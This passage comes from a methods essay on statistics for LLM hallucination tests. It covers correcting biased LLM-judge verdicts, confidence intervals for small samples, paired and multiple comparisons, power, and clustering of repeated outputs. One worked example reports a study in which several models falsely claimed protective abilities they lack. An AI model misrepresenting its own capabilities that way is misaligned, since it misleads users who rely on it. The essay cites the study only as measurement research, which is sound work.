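The weight λ sets how much the scorer counts. A weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 leaves the scorer out. The best weight here is about 0.63, which gives 25% + 0.63 × 2% = 26.3%. For a poor scorer the best weight is close to 0, so PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimate has no such safeguard, because it divides by J even when J is very small.

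*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight reduces the variance further. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons between pairs of models. The average width of a 90% interval ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen and from 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++.

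That is a large improvement over Rogan-Gladen, but not over using the human labels alone. The samples contained only about 41 to 49 human labels, for which the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval width of roughly 0.24 to 0.26. The judges were too inaccurate to add much, with estimated J values between 0.14 and 0.46.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much a judge adds. If r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, the human labels are worth about as much as

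number of labels / [1 − r² × (1 − number of labels / number of outputs)]

human labels without a judge. In the test of 1,100 outputs, r² is about 0.52, so the 100 labels are worth about 190. The gain is smaller when people label much of the test anyway. With 30 labels among 60 outputs and an r² of 0.5, the 30 labels are worth 40. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels per condition, with 15 as the minimum, and considers a judge with an r² below 0.2 not worth using.

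The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations of comparisons with no true difference, a biased yes-or-no judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a "significant" result about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The researcher also shouldn't use the labelled sample to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then be more accurate on that sample than on the rest of the test.

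The sample must be random because the balance between false alarms and misses changes with the hallucination rate. For example, the calibration set for the invented test has 100 outputs, 40 of which are hallucinations. The scorer misses 6 of these and wrongly flags 6 sound outputs, so its average error is zero and prediction-powered inference would leave the 30% unchanged. Rogan-Gladen gives 27% because it accounts for the test having fewer hallucinations than the calibration set.

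### One correction for two models

To compare two models, a researcher could measure the scorer's errors on one model's answers and use the result to correct both rates. This halves the labelling, but it works only if the scorer has the same error rates on both models' answers.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice exam questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels. The table shows the results for biology, with wrong answers as the positive class.

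| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Specificity | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Youden's J | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| True error rate | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Flagged rate | 30.1% | 17.4% |
| Rate after shared correction | 75.6% | 42.3% |

Gemma was better than Qwen by 4.8 points. The flagged rates made it look 12.7 points worse, because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. After the shared correction, Gemma looked 33 points worse, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

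The shared correction couldn't have fixed the order. When both models have the same Se and Sp, the specificity terms cancel in the subtraction, and the corrected difference is simply

(p₁ − p₂) / J.

The judge's raw verdicts put the hallucination rates in the wrong order. The correction then divided the difference between the rates by a positive number smaller than 1, which enlarged the difference without changing its sign.

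A little algebra shows how large the error in one model's rate can be. If the scorer's true values for a model are Se and Sp, but the researcher uses Se′, Sp′ and J′ from another model, the corrected rate is wrong by

[h(Se − Se′) + (1 − h)(Sp′ − Sp)] / J′.

For Gemma, the predicted overestimate is (0.234 × −0.047 + 0.766 × 0.242) / 0.382, or about 46 points. The observed overestimate was 52 points, and sampling noise could account for the difference.

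Because J′ is in the denominator, the same mismatch causes a larger error when the scorer is worse. If the numerator is 5 points, the corrected rate is wrong by 7 points when J′ is 0.75, 13 points when it is 0.382, and 53 points when it is 0.094. Random error from the test sample grows in the same proportion.

Correcting each model with its own labels removes the mismatch but can leave a lot of noise. For biology, the separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave a difference of almost zero, with an interval from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 to 15 points, about three times the true lead, and its intervals excluded the true value.

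The noise can make a corrected ranking worse than an uncorrected one. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When they used 10% of the data for calibration, the raw verdicts gave the right order in 86% of random splits, but the corrected rates did so in only 46%. When they used 40%, the corrected rates did better, at 75% against 61%. Correction also helped with Gemini-3-Flash, whose raw verdicts were worse. They never gave the right order, while the corrected rates gave it in 37% of splits.

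### When a calibration set still applies

Lee and colleagues present robustness to distribution shift as a main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen estimate. In their simulation, half of the test answers are correct, while the share of correct answers in the calibration set varies from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased across that range, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased.

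This robustness holds only if the mix of hallucinated and sound outputs changes while the scorer still flags the same share of hallucinations and the same share of sound outputs as before. That is plausible when the same model answers similar questions and gets more of them wrong.

Fiedler's objection applies when the error rates themselves change. For instance, a different model may write longer answers or explain correct answers in a way the judge doesn't follow. Lee and colleagues accept that response length, style or prompt type could break their assumption, and they suggest estimating the errors separately for groups such as short and long responses. The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics but differ on how safe the assumption is in practice. For comparisons between models, Fiedler's biology results are a good reason to check the assumption first.

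Fiedler recommends checking it by estimating J for each model and seeing whether the values differ. This would have given a clear warning for biology, but it can miss serious problems. Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on one model, and a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% on a second model. J is 0.6 for both, but using the second model's values for the first would put the first model's corrected rate 33 percentage points too high.

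Something similar seems to have happened with the engineering questions in the same study. Mistral Large flagged 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction put Gemma's lead at 20.8 points, but its true lead was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have shown the problem.

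The scorer's errors can also change with the prompt. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. Some prompts asked the model to reconsider its answer, and others insisted that the invented thing was real. Across all 288 replies the scorer had an F1 of 0.92, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the condition. With only 48 replies per condition, this variation could be due to chance. The reference labels also came from another language model, so they contain errors too.

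Correcting each condition separately left the difference between conditions uncertain. In one comparison, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 11.3 points higher when the model was told insistently that the thing existed than when it was neutrally asked to reconsider. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton got a much clearer result by having the reference model label the same 300 matched cases under both prompts, which gave a difference of 7.0 points and an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

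### Sensitivity to different kinds of hallucination

A scorer may catch one kind of hallucination much more often than another because detecting each kind requires different evidence. A search can show that a cited article doesn't exist, but spotting a wrong detail in a summary means comparing it with the source. An answer key may cover dates and names but not false premises. The rubric criteria that Farrow and colleagues added, for example, caught invented evidence much more often than treatment errors.

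Specificity can also vary, because some answers without hallucinations look more suspicious than others. Ravikumar's judge disagreed with the human labels on 2% of films, 8% of businesses and 22% of toys. The rate for toys is probably higher in part because they have long product names that are hard to match.

These differences can produce a false ranking of categories. Suppose a model hallucinates on 40% of prompts in each of two categories, and the scorer's specificity is 90% in both. If the scorer's sensitivity is 95% in one category and 50% in the other, it will flag 44% of replies in the first and 26% in the second. Correcting both rates with the same pooled sensitivity and specificity would widen this 18-point gap.

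Pooled sensitivity also depends on which hallucinations the calibration set contains. In the invented example, the 34 hallucinations caught out of 40 could consist of 20 out of 20 accepted false premises, 11 out of 12 invented sources and 3 out of 8 errors in summaries. Sensitivity would then be 85% overall but only 38% for summaries. If the test had a larger share of summaries, overall sensitivity would be lower and Lee and colleagues' assumption would fail, even with no change in the scorer or the model.

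Estimating sensitivity and specificity within each category would fix this, but it takes many labels. At Arawjo's recommended 30 per category, the four categories would need 120, twice the number of replies in the invented test. Even then, in a category with the 13% corrected rate of the ordinary factual questions, 30 random labels would include only about four hallucinations, far too few to estimate sensitivity. For a small test that compares categories, labelling every reply by hand takes fewer labels and is more accurate.

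## Uncertainty and comparison with few prompts

Suppose people have read all 60 replies in the invented test and found that the scorer was right about every one. The model still accepted false premises on 9 of only 15 questions, and another 15 questions would probably give a different count. A confidence interval estimates how much the count might vary.

### The rate being estimated

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, so the quantity of interest is the model's rate over that population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute, separates this from the rate on the fixed set of questions in the test. An interval for the rate on these 60 prompts needs to account only for randomness in the model's answers, while an interval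 that covers similar prompts must be wider because it also has to account for which prompts happened to be chosen. According to NIST, two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not over the population.

Researchers usually want to know the hallucination rate across a population of prompts, but few sample from one. Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed included handwritten items, 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. For handwritten prompts, an interval describes at best what would happen if the same person wrote more prompts in the same way.

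A small set of prompts can represent a very narrow population. In *Refusing the Impossible*, for example, models accepted invented JavaScript packages far more often than misspelled names of real packages. A researcher who wrote 15 prompts about invented packages and saw 14 failures would get an interval of about 70% to 99% for the failure rate on "nonexistent packages". That interval would be correct for similar prompts but badly wrong for misspelled names. Adding more prompts about invented packages would narrow the interval without making it apply to misspelled names.

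Similarly, an interval around the overall rate of 30% applies only to a population with equal shares of the four categories.

### The normal interval and two replacements

The usual 95% interval for a rate comes from the normal distribution. If k of n answers are hallucinated and p̂ = k/n, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 9 of 15, this gives 35% to 85%. For 0 of 15, p̂ is 0, so the part after the ± is also 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. As *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out, this implies certainty merely because the event did not occur in the sample. The formula can also produce impossible values, such as the negative lower limit for 3 of 15.

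The trouble is that the formula calculates the spread from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval instead tries out every possible true rate, works out the spread that each would produce, and keeps those that are reasonably compatible with the count. With z = 1.96, the result is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

When k is 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²). For 15 prompts, the upper limit is 3.84/18.84, or about 20%. This limit is reasonable because a model with a true rate of 20% would make no errors on 15 prompts about 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵).

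A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seem plausible before the test. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the distribution after the test (the posterior) is

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

The middle 95% of this distribution is the interval. The table applies all three methods to the invented test.

| Category | Hallucinated | Normal | Wilson | Beta posterior |
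|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-premise questions | 9 of 15 | 35% to 85% | 36% to 80% | 35% to 80% |
| Requests for sources | 6 of 15 | 15% to 65% | 20% to 64% | 20% to 65% |
| Ordinary factual questions | 3 of 15 | −0.2% to 40% | 7% to 45% | 7% to 46% |
| Summaries | 0 of 15 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 20% | 0% to 21% |
| All categories | 18 of 60 | 18% to 42% | 20% to 43% | 20% to 43% |

All of these intervals assume one answer per prompt and prompts that are unrelated to each other.

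### How often the intervals contain the true rate

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of tests. To check this, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical basis of the normal interval.) They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This produced 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the procedure five times.

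Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They did worse in smaller tests, while the coverage of Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95%. Bowyer and colleagues call the failure "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for 100 questions but is reasonable for a test with 15 prompts per category.

Arawjo simulated tests of that size and found that, with 15 items, normal intervals contained the true rate 69% of the time and Wilson intervals 96%. The normal intervals did so poorly partly because seven of the 12 true rates in the simulation were within ten points of 0% or 100%. With a true rate of 2%, for example, 74% of 15-item tests contain no errors, and the normal interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the normal intervals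 did better, at 85%, but still fell well short of 95%.

The harsher simulation is relevant to good models because their hallucination rates are often close to zero. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results to estimate their spread, doesn't help, because if all 15 observed answers are free of hallucinations, every resample will be too. Its intervals also covered the true rate 69% of the time.

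The coverage of 95% Wilson intervals can also fall below 95%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found coverage as low as 89%, for 11 items and a true rate of 95%. Clopper-Pearson intervals almost never have coverage below 95%, but they are wider. Wilson is still a sensible default for most small hallucination tests.

### Comparing two categories

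The Wilson intervals for false premises (36% to 80%) and ordinary questions (7% to 45%) overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. To judge whether the true rates differ, the researcher has to test the difference itself.

Fisher's exact test is the standard choice for small counts. The two categories have 30 answers in total, 12 of them hallucinated. If the category made no difference, the 12 hallucinated answers would be distributed at random among the 30, and at least nine would be in the false-premise group 3.0% of the time. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.06, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

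One can also calculate an interval for the 40-point difference. Newcombe's hybrid score method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better alternative to the normal interval, combines the two Wilson intervals. The lower limit is

0.40 − √[(0.60 − 0.36)² + (0.45 − 0.20)²] ≈ 0.05,

and the upper limit, calculated similarly, is 0.64. So this method puts the difference between 5 and 64 points and excludes zero, while Fisher's test does not reject it. Fisher's test is known to be conservative, which explains the disagreement. The result is borderline, and a researcher who tried both methods and reported only the favourable one would be misleading readers.

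### How many prompts a comparison needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. For two true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of prompts needed in each category for 80% power at the 0.05 level is approximately

[1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

| True rates | Prompts per category |
|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 23 |
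| 50% and 20% | 39 |
| 40% and 20% | 82 |
| 30% and 20% | 293 |

Fisher's test needs a few more prompts. The required number rises quickly as the difference between the two rates shrinks, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. With 15 prompts per category, the chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 60% and 20% is only about 62%. If one category has a true rate of 20%, the other has to be about 69% for that chance to reach 80%.

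A published table can make small tests look more sensitive than they are. *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of how well models perceive music, gives a minimum detectable difference of 30 points for 15 questions, falling to 2 points for 1,500. But each comparison used the models' accuracies on ten random subsets of the stated size, so the figure for 15 questions draws on up to 150. A researcher who has only 15 can't expect to detect a difference as small as 30 points.

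### Six comparisons among four categories

Four categories can be paired in six ways. If the true rates were all equal and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" result at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The actual chance is somewhat lower, because the pairs share categories, but it is still well above 5%. Fisher's test gives these p-values for the invented test:

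| Comparison | Hallucinated, out of 15 each | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| False premises and summaries | 9 and 0 | 0.0007 |
| Sources and summaries | 6 and 0 | 0.017 |
| False premises and ordinary questions | 9 and 3 | 0.060 |
| Ordinary questions and summaries | 3 and 0 | 0.22 |
| Sources and ordinary questions | 6 and 3 | 0.43 |
| False premises and sources | 9 and 6 | 0.47 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Only the first difference passes.

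Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which is less strict. It first compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold of 0.0083. Once that comparison passes, at least two categories differ, so at most three of the six pairs can be equal, as when three categories share a rate and the fourth differs. The next threshold is therefore 0.05/3 = 0.0167. The p-value for sources and summaries is 0.0169 before rounding, so it just fails.

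The one difference that remains significant after correction is the least informative about the model, because it compares errors of fact with errors of faithfulness, which the researcher had good reason to report separately anyway. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether questions with false premises produce more hallucinations than ordinary questions should name that single comparison before collecting any answers, and divide all 60 prompts between those two categories. With only one comparison, no correction is necessary, and 30 prompts per category would be enough to detect a difference between rates of 60% and 20% with more than 80% power.

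### When a difference is not significant

The observed rates for false premises and requests for sources differ by 20 points, and Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 14 points in the opposite direction to 49 points in the same direction. The data are compatible with equal rates and with a very large difference, so the p-value of 0.47 does not show that the two are equally risky.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift when different models use them, is unusually open about its limited statistical power. None of its six comparisons was significant at the corrected threshold of 0.0083. On one measure, the observed effect was 0.009, but the study had 80% power only for effects of about 0.033 or more. Detecting an effect as small as the observed one would have required roughly 10 to 15 times as many cases. The paper concludes that its null result is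 at least as consistent with a small real effect as with none.

To show that two categories are practically equal, a researcher first has to choose the largest difference that would not matter. If that is 10 points, the whole interval for the difference must lie between −10 and +10. With both rates near 30%, this takes at least about 160 prompts per category, even if the two observed rates are identical.

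### Two models on the same prompts

Fisher's test suits the comparison of categories because each category has its own prompts. When two models answer the same prompts, it throws away useful information. Some prompts are hard for every model, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of that shared variation. In an example by Miller, two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, so comparing them prompt by prompt halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's paper gives the reduction as a third, but its own figures imply a half.)

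Suppose a second model answers the same 60 prompts and hallucinates on 10, compared with 18 for the first.

| | Second model hallucinates | Second model is sound |
|---|---|---|
| First model hallucinates | 8 | 10 |
| First model is sound | 2 | 40 |

McNemar's test uses only the 12 prompts on which the models disagree, because the other 48 don't indicate which model is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 12 tosses split 10 to 2 or more unevenly 3.9% of the time, so the p-value is 0.039. Fisher's test on the totals, 18 of 60 and 10 of 60, gives a p-value of 0.13. For small samples, Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.022.

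Arawjo recommends calculating the confidence interval with the Bonett-Price method, which adds one imaginary prompt to each of the two kinds of disagreement before applying a normal-approximation formula. The resulting interval puts the first model's rate about 2 to 24 points above the second's.

The number of disagreements matters more than the number of prompts. The smallest difference detectable at the 0.05 level with 80% power is about 2.8 × √(d/n), where d is the share of prompts on which the models disagree and n is the number of prompts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this formula to explain why a 3.0-point gain in its results was more informative than a 3.5-point gain. The two systems behind the smaller gain rarely disagreed, so the measured difference was less noisy.

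The formula can give impossible results when there are very few disagreements. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with about 26 items in each of 12 languages, calculates that two systems disagreeing on 25% of the items in one language would need a gap of 34 points, using a stricter threshold of 0.01. But the gap can't exceed 25 points even if one system wins every disagreement, so the test can't reach 80% power for such a pair. *PolyRoute* rightly doesn't rank systems within a language.

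The exact McNemar test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, even if they all favor the same model. Two models that disagree on a fifth of 15 prompts have only three disagreements, too few for the test to find a significant difference.

McNemar's test also works for one model tested on matched pairs of prompts, such as the neutral and loaded questions about Norway and the European Union. A researcher testing the effect of presupposition with 30 prompts could therefore learn more from 15 matched pairs than from two unrelated groups of 15.

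### What a handful of prompts can establish

One verified case proves that a failure can occur, and small tests are fairly good at finding failures that aren't rare. If the true error rate is 10%, 15 prompts have a 79% chance of producing at least one error. The chance falls to 54% at an error rate of 5%, and to 14% at 1%.

Very large differences show up in small samples too. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) measured how often eight models claimed protective abilities that they don't have, with 100 sessions for each condition. On average across six scenarios, Claude did so in 10% of sessions with a one-way framing and 97% with a conversational one. With only 15 sessions of each kind, a typical result might be 2 sessions with false claims against 14, and Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.00002. Even with five sessions of each kind, a result of none against five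 would give 0.008.

The effect also went in the same direction in all eight models, which would happen only 0.8% of the time if the framing made no difference. But its size varied a lot. For Qwen the rates were 34% and 48%, and a researcher would need about 200 sessions per condition to detect that difference reliably. With 15, a test would probably have found the effect in Claude and missed it in Qwen, and a careless reader might have concluded that the framing didn't affect Qwen.

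### Bayesian intervals and their priors

For a single rate, the Beta posterior and the Wilson interval are almost the same, so the choice between them matters little. Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods mainly because they extend more easily to complicated cases, such as F1 scores, and because people can use them to answer the questions they actually have. With uniform priors, there is about a 98.5% probability that the model's true rate is higher for false premises than for ordinary questions. A p-value of 0.06 can't be interpreted as this kind of probability, though people often read it that way.

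The comparison also shows why Fisher's test is conservative. Its one-sided p-value of 3.0% equals the Bayesian probability that ordinary questions actually have the higher error rate, calculated with the priors that most favor that conclusion. Using these priors amounts to assuming at the start that false premises never cause errors and ordinary questions always do. With uniform priors, the probability is 1.5%.

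The standard objection is that the result depends on the prior, and this dependence can be heavy when there is little data. For 0 of 15 summaries, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 21%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), another common choice meant to be neutral, gives 15%. A researcher convinced by earlier work that the rate is about 2% might use Beta(2, 98), which carries as much weight as 100 earlier summaries. The estimate after the test would then be 1.7%. If the model had hallucinated in three of the 15 summaries, the estimate would still be only 4.3%, and it would mostly reflect the researcher's prior opinion.

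Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors to avoid this, but their main simulation favours that choice. They drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, as the prior assumes, so a Bayesian 95% interval must contain the true rate 95% of the time on average. The Wilson interval, which uses no prior, did about as well. They also reran the simulations with true rates that were mostly high or mostly low, and report that the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the true rate at least as often as the normal ones. This is reassuring, but only to a degree, because the normal interval is a weak baseline.

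The evidence conflicts on which interval to use when comparing two models on the same prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that their Bayesian method for paired results had much better coverage in small samples than the non-Bayesian alternatives they tried. In later simulations, Arawjo found that the Bonett-Price interval did better than the Bayesian method on worst-case coverage and false positives, and that the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 items. Arawjo's simulations covered a wider range of conditions, including very lopsided disagreements, so Bonett-Price is probably the safer choice for now. If a paper reports the four counts from the table of agreements and disagreements, readers can calculate either interval or apply their own prior.

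## Why repeated outputs do not enlarge the sample

The intervals for the invented test assume one reply per prompt. Sending each of the 60 prompts ten times would produce 600 replies, but treating them as independent evidence to narrow the intervals would be pseudoreplication. If the model has learned the false claim that Norway left the European Union, for example, it will probably repeat the error in most of its ten replies, so the last nine add little information.

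### Five levels of variation

The results of a hallucination test can vary at five levels, each nested inside the one above it.

| Level | What changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, such as another false premise about another country |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the same question |
| Reply | The model's answer to the same wording |
| Scorer run | The scorer's verdict on the same answer |
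| Claim or token | The part of one answer under examination |

Anything odd about a prompt affects every paraphrase, reply, verdict and claim below it. Repeating a lower level can't average that oddity away.

Thirty paraphrases of a question about Norway still test only one fact. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as one unit, which reduces 670 outputs in one of its tests to 52 units. Paraphrases are still useful because they show whether a model's answers depend on the wording, which a single prompt can't. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes "prompt multiplicity", in which changing the prompt's structure alters a model's answers to individual questions while its average accuracy stays similar.

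Scorer runs can be noisy too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges repeatedly scored responses to 29 questions, and 44.7% of the variance came from the judges' own inconsistency on the same question. A single score had a margin of error of 1.2 points, while competing responses differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average. Averaging several runs would reduce that noise, but it wouldn't remove a bias caused by the judge's instructions, which stays the same from run to run (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026).

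Claims cluster as well. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, tested 18 configurations of AI agents and counted the claims that were hallucinated or that it could not verify. In every configuration, a tenth of the questions accounted for 38% to 93% of those claims. A thousand claims from 60 replies therefore provide far less information than a thousand independent observations.

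### The design effect

The design effect measures how much repetition overstates the evidence. If each prompt has m replies, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if two replies to the same prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 if they always get the same verdict. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the number of independent replies that would give an equally precise estimate.

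Suppose 60 prompts get 10 replies each, and the correlation between replies to the same prompt, ρ, is 0.7. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so the 600 replies give as much information as about 82 independent ones. Collecting more replies to the same prompts could never raise that number above 60/0.7, or about 86.

The right interval depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Calculation | 95% interval around 30% |
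|---|---|
| Rate on these 60 prompts, ten replies each | 28% to 32% |
| All 600 replies treated as independent | 26% to 34% |
| Rate on similar prompts, ten replies each | 20% to 40% |
| Rate on similar prompts, one reply each | 18% to 42% |

An interval calculated as if all replies were independent is too wide for the hallucination rate on these prompts, because the calculation includes lasting differences between prompts as if they were randomness in the replies. The interval is much too narrow for the rate on similar prompts.

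Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors in a test of 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. The median ρ was 0.744. The pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, the test could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

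### Clustered standard errors

A researcher doesn't need to know ρ in advance. The clustered standard error estimates the effect of repetition from the data. Miller gives it as

√[SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)].

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of replies, s is 1 for a hallucinated reply and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average of s. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different replies to the same prompt. If replies to the same prompt tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

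In an extreme case, 6 of the 15 requests for sources produce a hallucination all ten times and the other 9 never do. The rate is 40%, and the ordinary formula gives SE² = 0.24/150 = 0.0016, a standard error of 4 points. Each prompt has 90 ordered pairs of replies. The product of the two replies' deviations from the 40% rate is 0.6² = 0.36 for the six prompts that always produce a hallucination and 0.4² = 0.16 for the nine that never do. Over all pairs, these products sum to 324, and dividing by 150² gives 0.0144. Adding this to SE² gives 0.016, so the clustered standard error is √0.016, or 12.6 points, the same as with one reply to each of the 15 prompts.

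The same correction works for other kinds of cluster, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on the reading test DROP and 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages.

Clustering corrects the standard error, but Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations of clustered tests that normal intervals built on it still contained the true rate too rarely when there were few prompts. The formula estimates the variation between prompts from only a few of them, and the normal interval does not account for the error in that estimate. With only one prompt, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero however much the replies vary. It also gives zero when 15 prompts produce no hallucinations.

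Only one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues compared, a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each cluster, had the right coverage at every sample size. They simulated the data from the same model that this method assumes, so its coverage may be worse on real test data.

### When more replies help

Sampling unlimited replies to each prompt, instead of one, would narrow the interval for similar prompts by a fraction of 1 − √ρ. At the median ρ that Zhou and colleagues found, the reduction is only 14%. In Miller's example, questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, which implies a ρ of 1/3 and a reduction of 42%.

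The low figure is partly due to the programming problems, because on average the models got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of them. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, which makes replies more alike, so a hallucination test at a higher temperature could gain more from repetition. Lowering the temperature to make the replies agree doesn't help, because it can turn uncertainty within each question into larger differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples, lowering it triples the variance that resampling can't remove.

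Repeating prompts is most useful when comparing two models on the same prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that much of the variation between prompts cancels out in such comparisons, and that most of the remaining variation usually comes from randomness in the replies. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between a typical pair of models must be about 8 points to be statistically significant with one answer per problem, but only 2 to 4 points when many answers per problem are averaged.

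That advantage disappears when a researcher compares categories of hallucination, because each category has its own prompts and the differences between those prompts don't cancel. By collecting more replies, the researcher can learn how reliably the model fails on the 15 false-premise questions in the invented test, but needs more questions to learn whether false premises in general cause more errors than requests for sources.

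Cost matters too. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the best number of replies per prompt is

√[(1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new prompt / cost of another reply].

If ρ is 0.7 and a new prompt costs 20 times as much as another scored reply, the best number of replies per prompt is about three. Two or three replies per prompt are also enough to estimate ρ roughly, which is impossible with only one.

### Korun's three types

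Korun's study of GPT-2 is useful to examine in detail because it reports many of its tests with both prompts and tokens (words or pieces of words) as the unit of evidence. It tests a taxonomy from an earlier paper by Korun, *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), which is based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Related tokens tend to form clusters, and the taxonomy defines each type of hallucination by its position relative to them:

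- Type 1, centre drift: a vague prompt gives the model little to go on, and the output drifts towards generic words.
- Type 2, wrong-well convergence: the model settles on a coherent but wrong meaning of an ambiguous prompt.
- Type 3, coverage gap: the prompt combines ideas that the training data never combined, so no cluster fits.

Korun ran two experiments, each with 20 runs that used different random seeds. In each run, GPT-2 continued each of the 45 prompts for 60 tokens, which gave about 900 tokens per type. The two experiments produced different texts from the same prompts. One measured each token's static embedding, which is its fixed entry in the model's vocabulary and is the same in any context. The other measured the hidden state, which is the model's internal representation when it generates the token.

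The differences were clearest in the norm, the length of the embedding when treated as an arrow from the origin. The table shows in how many of the 20 runs per experiment the norm differed significantly, using one average per prompt.

| Types compared | Static embedding | Static embedding, corrected for multiple comparisons | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 18 | 14 | 3 |
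| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Type 3 had the highest static norm in all 20 runs and the lowest hidden-state norm in 19. Korun concludes that type 3 is the most distinctive failure and that the lack of separation between types 1 and 2 is "genuine" in a model of this size.

The taxonomy did not predict the strongest result, the unusual norm for type 3. It predicted that type 3 would align weakly with every cluster. It also predicted that the signatures would appear in hidden states and not in static embeddings, and Korun acknowledges that this prediction partly failed.

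The taxonomy's own rules for classifying tokens did little better than guessing. Using static embeddings, they assigned 29.5% of tokens to the intended type. Korun compares this with a chance level of 33%, but the rules left about 16% of tokens unclassified, so they would assign about 28% to the intended type even if the type of prompt made no difference.

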